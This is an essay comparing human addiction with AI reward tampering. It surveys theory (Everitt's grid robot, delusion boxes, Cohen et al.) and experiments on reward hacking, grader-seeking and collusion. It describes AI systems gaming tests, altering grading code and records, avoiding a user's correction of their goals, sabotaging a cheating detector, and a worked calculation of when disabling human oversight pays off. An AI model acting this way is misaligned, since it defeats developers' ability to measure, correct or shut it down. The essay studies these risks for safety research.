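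Allcott and colleagues found that people who were paid to use their phones less kept using them less after the payments ended, so using the apps seems to be partly a habit. They also concluded that people give too little thought to how using the apps today will affect their desire to use them tomorrow. That conclusion counts against Becker and Murphy's assumption that people plan for this effect.

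Many people turn down such offers. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account, but they would lose the money in it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account were still three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. Most smokers in many countries say in surveys that they want to quit, but far fewer may be willing to give anything up to do so.

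Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, seems to weaken some people's desire for alcohol as well as food. In a trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 people with alcohol use disorder weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but did not drink on fewer days.

None of the 48 participants was seeking treatment, so the trial shows that a drug can weaken the desire to drink, but not that drinkers want this. There is better evidence that people want to weaken their desire for food. In a 2024 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults said they had taken a drug of this type. Some took it for diabetes, but many paid a lot of money partly to feel less hungry.

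### Whether these people are pursuing reward in the long run

A defender of the costs reading can say that all these people are seeking more reward. The gambler expects to enjoy the money and the marriage they would lose by gambling, and the dieter expects to enjoy being thinner and healthier. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible, but knows that smaller pleasures will tempt them, has good reason to block their own access to those temptations.

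This objection mostly succeeds. Paying for a limit is strong evidence that people disagree with their own later choices, which is a problem for Becker and Murphy. But people could be weighing pleasure tonight against pleasure next year, without valuing anything other than pleasure.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein makes a similar argument about the experience machine. He thinks even the preference for reality comes from a desire for pleasure, because pleasure determines how all our desires form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts a weaker version, in which people refuse partly to avoid the immediate distress of deciding to leave their lives behind. Some people avoid the dentist for a similar reason, even though going would save them pain later.

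Rowland's result is harder to explain this way, since neither life would give Boris more pleasure and the people advising him had nothing to gain. Silverstein could reply that past pleasures had taught the advisers to prefer reality. That may be true, but pleasure can produce a desire for something other than pleasure. Alex Turner similarly describes reward as a cause of people's values, not as their goal.

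### Studies that could separate the readings

Researchers could ask people who are addicted to a drug to choose between a treatment that makes the drug harmless and one that removes their desire for it. Those who object only to the drug's drawbacks should choose the first treatment, and those who object to what the drug has done to their priorities should choose the second.

Vaping has already given smokers something like the first treatment, since it supplies nicotine with much less harm than smoking. In a British trial published by Peter Hajek and colleagues in 2019, 80% of the people who quit smoking with e-cigarettes were still vaping a year later, while only 9% of those who quit with patches, gum or similar products were still using them. Most of the successful vapers evidently wanted to avoid smoking's harm more than they wanted to stop using nicotine, as the costs reading predicts.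 Some may have tried to stop vaping and failed, so a direct choice between the two treatments would be better evidence.

Another study could ask people whether they would take each of two imaginary pills, both free, safe and equally pleasant. One would leave what they care about unchanged, and the other would gradually make them care less about their friends and work, without making them less happy. If people care only about costs and pleasure, they should accept both pills about equally often. If people refuse drugs to protect what they care about, many who accept the first pill should refuse the second.

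Researchers could test how exposure affects the answers by questioning people in an emergency department before any of them received an opioid, and again months later. They could compare the patients of frequent and infrequent prescribers, as Michael Barnett and his colleagues did. If the answers of the frequent prescribers' patients changed more, the drugs would probably be the reason. The answers might still not show whether the patients had discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one.

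Telling people that a pill is safe could also make them keener on it just by making them think more about safety. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) set how much each feature of an option was worth to participants, and they reacted much more to some features than to others. When he told them the value of a desirable feature, they paid far more attention to it, even if they already knew the value. To test for this effect, a comparison group could read an equally prominent sentence about something they already know, such as how pleasant the pill is.

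## Whether AI reward tampering would carry the costs that deter drug users

An AI system that could alter its own reward might come closer than any drug user to having a source of reward with no drawbacks. If people refuse drugs mainly because of the drawbacks, whether such a system tampers with its reward could depend on how many of them it would face.

Suppose a program scores an AI system's work during training, and the system finds a way to overwrite the stored scores.

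| Cost to a drug user | Would the AI system face it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | No | A stored number is worth as much the thousandth time as the first. |
| Bodily harm | Hardly | Overwriting a number damages no hardware, though further training on false scores could erode the system's other skills. |
| Impaired thinking | Depends on the design | The system stays as capable as before, unless the reward also steers its thinking or it has to fake its own senses. |
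| Price | Mainly at the start | Finding a way in takes effort, but after that each use costs almost nothing. |
| Uncertainty about the effect | Less than a person | A system that can read the scoring program can work out what a change would do, but nobody can work out how heroin will feel to them. |
| Stigma | Depends on what it cares about | Disapproval deters only a system that cares what people think or what they might do next. |
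| Legal penalty | Yes, in another form | Courts can't jail a program, but its developers can detect the tampering, retrain the system or shut it down. |
| Damage to other goals | Depends on whether it has any | A system that wants only reward has nothing else to lose, while one that wants to cure a disease might stop working on the cure. |

Tolerance was the largest single drawback for the planner who added up the costs of a year's drug use, taking 73 points off its value. Tolerance lowers r itself in a drug user. An AI system that tampered with its reward would not lose those points, because its r would not fall. In the update rule from the pizza example, V would rise to its maximum and stay there. Tomasik points out that a simple learner with no boredom or diminishing returns might exploit a single source of reward until it died, and he imagines a light-seeking robot pressed against a lightbulb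 forever.

Researchers disagree about whether reward tampering would impair an AI's thinking. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes researchers who see no reason why faking its reward would cloud an advanced agent's mind the way heroin clouds a user's. Steven Byrnes thinks it would in a system built like a brain, where a reward-like signal also determines which thoughts to pursue. If that signal were stuck at its maximum, every thought would seem excellent, so the system couldn't plan.

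Tampering could also deprive a system of accurate information about its surroundings. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. If the car also needs that receiver to navigate, it has some reason not to tamper with it, but that reason disappears if the reward depends on a separate sensor.

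### When an agent gains by tampering

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it receives. By this definition, an agent that maximises reward will often have an incentive to tamper. One exception is an agent whose reward is at its maximum whatever happens.

Their main example is a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, but their reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the function. The robot can also change either sign by standing on a special tile.

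Suppose the grid contains two rocks and one diamond. If the robot lets the user correct the function and then fetches the diamond, it earns 1 at each step. If it avoids the user and fetches the rocks, it earns 2. But if it changes the sign for diamonds to +1 and fetches everything, it earns 3, so a robot that maximises the reward it receives will tamper.

Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimises its reward a reinforcement learning agent. Their argument therefore shows what such an agent would do, but not that training produces one. Alex Turner disputes that it does.

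A drug's uncertain effect deters people, but an agent may be able to reduce its uncertainty by exploring. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it observes, including its reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarises their argument. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let r be the agent's average reward without the box, and let p be its estimate of the probability that the box exists. The box always gives a reward of 1, so

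value of trying to use the box ≥ p

value of doing without it ≤ rp + (1 − p)

If r is 0.6 and p is 0.5, using the box is worth at least 0.5 and not using it is worth at most 0.8, so these bounds don't show which is better. If exploration raises p to 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and not using it at most 0.68, so the agent uses the box. With r at 0.6, the bounds favor the box once p exceeds about 0.71. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

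*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes. If the agent receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person, it could conclude that the reward depends on people smiling or on the camera registering a smile. Both explanations fit everything it has seen. According to the University of Oxford, an advanced agent should test the second explanation, for example by gluing a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. If the reward keeps coming, the agent becomes hooked on the photograph, much like a heroin addict.

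People could run a similar test by trying heroin, but most never do. On the values reading, they refuse because they already care about things they might lose by trying it. Cohen and colleagues' agent is still trying to find out what its goal is, so it has no settled goal that the test could threaten. Their argument therefore applies less clearly to a system that already cares about people's happiness when it discovers that it could cover the camera. They would reply that it is hard to teach such a goal through reward, because no observation can rule out that the reward itself was the goal.

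### Judging the future by present goals

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he foresees that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, which he values now. Turner gave the same kind of reason for the dog lover.

Several researchers have proposed AI systems that choose this way. Abram Demski describes a planner that uses its current reward box to score the futures it imagines, and he calls this type of system an observation-utility agent. Daniel Dewey proposed that such an agent could also be unsure of its goal and learn about it from evidence, without gaining a reason to make the goal easier to satisfy.

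In the grid example, this removes the incentive to tamper. The robot now scores every future with its current function, which gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If it used the tile to change the sign for diamonds, it would later fetch all three objects, which scores 2 − 1 = 1 by the current function. Fetching only the rocks scores 2, so the robot leaves the tile alone.

Unfortunately, the robot also avoids the user, because the user might correct its reward function. After the correction it would fetch the diamond and leave the rocks, which its current function scores at −1. An agent that protects its current goals will protect them even when they are mistaken, just as someone's present values might lead them to refuse a change that would do them good.

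Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent plans as though its goals will never change. It has no reason to change the signs or to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But it has less reason to guard its goals against accidents. A person who planned like this would see nothing to gain from heroin, but would ignore the risk of becoming an addict with different priorities. Everitt and colleagues think the better design depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function or for people to be able to change it.

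Judging futures by present goals prevents tampering only if those goals are about the world. A system that now wants the stored number to be high has a reason to overwrite it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a related point about Hibbard's proposal, with an example of a goal that is directly served by self-delusion. Hibbard's proposal therefore works for a system that resembles people as the values reading describes them, but it does not explain how training would produce such a system.

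An agent can also leave its reward function alone and give it false input. In another version of the grid, the robot can attach little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, so that the reward function detects diamonds everywhere.

Hibbard's solution is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. He gives the example of caring whether his dogs are happy. He can't see them as he writes, but he judges that they are happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A convincing film of happy dogs would not satisfy him, since he would know it was a film. Similarly, a robot that remembers attaching the pictures knows it has no more diamonds than before.

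He demonstrates this with two simple examples rather than a general proof. The designer also has to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned anything, and the agent must then find something in its own model that matches the description. This may be manageable for "a diamond", but it is much harder for "a satisfied customer". Demski warns that when the goal depends on a person's judgement, the agent may find it easier to manipulate the person than to do what they want. It could do this without changing its code or tampering with its reward function.

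### How fear of shutdown could add danger

The threat of arrest made drug use less attractive to the planner who cared only about reward. Byrnes thinks the threat of retraining or shutdown could make a capable AI system more dangerous instead of deterring it. A system that considers wireheading would expect people to notice, switch it off and repair the fault, so it would have a reason to look for a plan that stops them.

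Suppose a system cares only about its reward over the next 100 days. Honest work earns 6 points a day and tampering earns 10, but people stop any tampering after five days, and the system then earns nothing. It could instead spend the first 20 days, without reward, trying to disable their oversight, with probability q of success. If it succeeds, it can tamper undisturbed for the remaining 80 days, and if it fails, it gets nothing. The last column shows the results if the system can set its reward to 100 points a day.

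| Plan | Tampering earns 10 a day | Tampering earns 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 600 | 600 |
| Tamper and be stopped | 50 | 500 |
| Disable oversight, then tamper | 800 × q | 8,000 × q |

The threat of shutdown prevents simple tampering in both columns. Disabling the oversight is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 75% at 10 points a day, or above 7.5% at 100 points a day. If nobody were going to intervene, the system would tamper immediately and have no reason to disable anything.

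Raising the reward for honest work would help in the first column. At 9 points a day, honest work would be worth 900 points, more than tampering would yield even if it were certain to succeed. The higher reward resembles the vouchers that clinics give cocaine users for staying abstinent. It would be much less effective in the second column, where the system can set its own reward far higher than people would offer.

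A short-sighted system would be less of a threat. If it looked only five days ahead, it would tamper for 50 points instead of working for 30, and people would stop it. Giving the future too little weight, which can lead a person into addiction, might prevent a much worse plan in an AI system. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, which they call myopia, as one of several possible solutions, but they have concerns about all of them.

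Cohen and colleagues also expect an advanced agent to keep defending its reward after it has taken control. According to the University of Oxford's account, the agent could always use more energy to make its sensors safer, even against something as unlikely as a comet strike. The researchers conclude that it would eventually compete with people for the energy they need to grow food.

This conclusion depends on assumptions about the agent, including that it plans far ahead and keeps pursuing tiny improvements in its expected reward. Heroin users show little of this behaviour. They may hide from the police, but they can't expect to stop the police from operating, and many still care about things other than heroin. We can therefore infer little from their behaviour about a system that could realistically disable its overseers and cared only about reward.

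### Systems that receive no reward after training

Many AI systems receive no reward signal after training. A chatbot of this kind answers questions with fixed internal settings, and no program scores its answers to adjust those settings. Even if it broke into every computer its developers own, it would find no current reward to increase. In this respect, it resembles someone who has taken enough naltrexone to block heroin's effects completely.

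Everitt and colleagues write that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment where its reward is computed. The clearest case is a system that keeps learning while people use it. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details for later work.

Without a reward signal, a single act of tampering also can't addict the system the way a dose of a drug might addict a person. A system with fixed settings has no credit assignment, so even successful tampering would not make it more likely to tamper again next week. A system with a memory might still repeat the tampering within a task, just as the network in Gwern's lever example changed its behaviour without further training.

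But if the system learned to seek reward during training, the desire may remain. Like the man who took naltrexone but never drank, a system with fixed settings would not learn to value the score less when no reward came, so it could keep trying to raise a score that nobody is recording. Developers may also train a later version on its conversations, and a system that knows this could still try to influence future rewards.

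Tampering most resembles drug use when it happens during training, because the reward is real then and a successful attempt can make the next one more likely. Turner's advice to keep the reward button away from an AI early in its training applies most directly to this case.

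## What trained AI systems do when their reward is within reach

An AI system can cheat the program that grades its work, alter the process that computes its reward, or pursue reward for its own sake. Researchers have documented many cases of cheating but far fewer of tampering. They have only recently found ways to test whether a system is pursuing reward.

### Tampering in experiments

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave it a task in which it could edit what appeared to be the code that computed its reward. They had never rewarded it for doing this, but it rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or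 about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that had not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered with the reward code in 100,000 attempts.

In some later experiments, tampering increases a model's reward during training. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. The grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but an outside measure of quality determined their reward.

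One task was to summarise a news article in a sentence. When the models' own grades set the reward, the grades rose to about 0.95 while an outside measure of quality stayed at about 0.05. Models that were rewarded on the outside measure and did not grade themselves scored about 0.20 on it. But models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on the reward, compared with 0.92 when the grades set it, so more than half of the inflation may be ordinary overconfidence.

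Training would have strengthened the habit of giving high grades whether or not these models wanted reward. The researchers had also given them the button, so using it broke no rule.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes a stranger result. A small program learns to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earns it up to 1 point. It also has three artificial needs, somewhat like hunger, and earns extra reward for relieving them. Each need starts at 0.5, and the program's total discomfort is the sum of their squares:

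0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

The extra reward at each step is the fall in this total, so a program can't gain more than 0.75 from its needs over a whole attempt. Metoyer then gave some programs a button that set all three needs to zero. The first press gives a reward of up to 0.75. In one version the needs grow back by 1/160 per step, so a second press one step later gives only 3 × (1/160)² ≈ 0.0001. A program that maximized its reward would press once or twice and then go to the goal, which would earn it at least 1.46 points on every layout Metoyer checked.

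The number of training runs that ended with a program able to solve the task fell from 71 out of 80 without the button to 2 out of 80 with it. In a second task, the button cut successes from 20 out of 20 to none. The programs failed to learn rather than coming to prefer the button. They kept choosing among their seven actions almost at random, and so missed most of the reward they could have had. Olds and Milner's rats, by contrast, pressed compulsively.

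Deducting 0.1 points per button press restored performance on the task in every run, but deducting 0.01 points did so in only 3 of 20 runs. A modest penalty can therefore keep a very simple learner on its task, even if it has no values to protect. These programs are far simpler than a language model, and they had the button from the beginning of training.

### Cheating on tests

METR is a non-profit that tests the abilities of leading AI models, often before their release. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 often tried to get a high score by exploiting or altering the grading program instead of doing the task. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in roughly 30% of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one research task, METR found cheating in every run. The research tasks were harder, and o3 could read the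 whole grading program, which may have made cheating easier or prompted o3 to try it.

Ignorance doesn't explain this behaviour well. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. METR also added different sentences to the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

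| Sentence added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which could easily be chance. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in other scenarios and also found that o3 cheated the most, often after being told not to.

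METR paid people to do the same tasks, offering more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Participants may also have feared getting caught.

The money gave these people a reason to cheat, but o3 received no reward for cheating in METR's tests, because the tests do not train the model. METR thinks that cheating earned reward in training and that the behaviour carried over to similar tasks. Similarly, when the Geneva mice returned after a month, they pressed eagerly for a light that no longer brought stimulation.

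By 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil the measurement of what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the estimate in METR (2026) depends almost entirely on how the evaluators count runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
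|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it warns that the wording of a task can affect the rate of cheating.

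More capable models generally cheated more in two comparisons that Rogero describes, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. In a third comparison, more capable models cheated less. The difficulty of the task may matter more than capability, because some models that do not cheat on standard tasks start to cheat on harder versions, where honest work is less likely to earn the reward. Rats likewise chose sweet water over cocaine until the water took much more work to get.

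### What models learn from cheating in training

In a November 2025 paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used documents to teach a model several ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about pretending to have good ones. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in casual conversation but, as Rogero notes, not in more complex tasks.

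The researchers also trained models with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

Both groups of models used the same cheats and received the same reward, yet they learned different things, as Turner's account of credit assignment predicts. Reward may strengthen a general willingness to deceive people when a model cheats against its instructions, but only strengthen instruction-following when it cheats with permission. A theory in which reward simply teaches learners to want more reward does not predict this difference.

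How developers give a model permission to cheat seems to matter. One instruction in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model to cheat whenever it can, to help find weaknesses in the training tasks, and describes this as "helpful, aligned behavior". But in the same paper, training a model on synthetic documents did not protect it against the wider misbehaviour.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how closely cheating can depend on its surroundings. Two small models were trained on number puzzles with instructions that included a sentence pointing to a loophole, and they learned to exploit it almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared. The veterans who stopped using heroin after leaving Vietnam had also left the surroundings in which they took it, but unlike the models, they had family and police to give them other reasons to stop.

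### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

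The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grading program worked, not to steal answers. They already knew how to produce the correct answers. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it.

The agents also tried to interfere with the grading process and with the records of their own actions. This goes beyond exploiting a weak test and is close to reward tampering, although a test of this kind would not normally train the model. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small, successful alterations. METR found no sign that the agents achieved their larger aim of fooling the grader in general during the period it studied.

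The whole episode is hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own reward. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Many of these volunteers thought they would fail anyway, but METR also attributes the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also reports that at least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious.

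METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system for more than two months during training, and argues that this reinforced their habit of looking for exploits together. If so, the agents in July had a long history of successful exploits. But the evidence is incomplete, because METR's investigators spent only six days on the premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

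### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that seeks to help its developers will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguished between the two by changing what models believed. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

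The researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to do a task that they could finish only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor that they would not use it.

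| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing in a ruthless grader changed its behaviour little, while believing in an honest grader changed it a great deal. It could evidently keep a promise, and whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

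The researchers also ran similar tests on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less.

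Højmark and colleagues also tested whether models that had learned to cheat had learned anything broader. They used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks whose tests they could tamper with. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so memorised tricks would not explain the change.

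Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 forms an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model against that representation, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. The model had apparently been using the representation to score well.

None of this establishes that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whatever the reason. A model might please its grader to avoid modification, as an employee might please a manager to keep a job. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run, and training on invented documents could change a model in ways the researchers did not intend.

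The models' written reasoning has not resolved the question. OpenAI found that by the end of this training, o3's reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning with layers of guesses about what the testers want the model to think, and such reasoning would support almost any interpretation. In that environment, the released o3 scored lower than a version from late in training, and a commenter suggested that safety training might be the reason.

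A more sceptical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, doubts that some of the published transcripts support the researchers' claims about them. It also notes that successful cheating remained very rare in the part of o3's training where reasoning about graders increased. If so, rewarded cheating is probably not the main cause of the increase. Working out what a grader rewards also helps with honest work.

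### Reward-seeking or learned habits

This evidence could mean that learners take reward once they can reach it, or that training reinforced particular tricks, which models then repeat in similar situations. The puzzle models that stopped cheating when one sentence was removed fit the second interpretation well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not, because they invented elaborate new methods when the obvious ones failed. Redwood's models don't either, because they responded to made-up preferences unrelated to their cheats.

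A third possibility is that training strengthened a general habit of finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it. This fits more of the evidence than either of the other two. A model with this habit would cheat in new ways and change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, as o3 did. It would also keep trying to pass tests that gave no reward. But it need not pursue the reward signal itself, and might not try to increase a stored number unconnected to any task.

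Turner's test for strong reward-seeking was whether an agent would choose the reward without the pizza. Of these experiments, the one by Denison and colleagues came closest to offering that choice, because it let a model edit its reward code. The model almost always left the code alone. It is much less capable than 2026 models, though, so this result is weak evidence about them.

When models such as o3 cheat, they are more like someone who has taken a drug many times than someone who has never tried one. They were trained on enormous numbers of graded tasks, and whenever cheating succeeded, the training strengthened whatever led to it. o3 could say that its plan went against the user's wishes and still propose it, much as many smokers say they want to quit but keep smoking. That most people have never wanted heroin is therefore little reassurance about such a model.

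A model that has never earned reward by tampering with the reward itself is better compared to a person who has never tried the drug. Denison's model was an intermediate case because it had earned reward for milder forms of gaming, much as a person who misuses painkillers has used opioids but not heroin. Only a small minority of painkiller misusers went on to heroin within five years, and the model tampered in only a tiny share of its attempts. The two rates are not comparable, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of a single model's attempts. If tampering earns reward during training, a model may not stay inexperienced for long.
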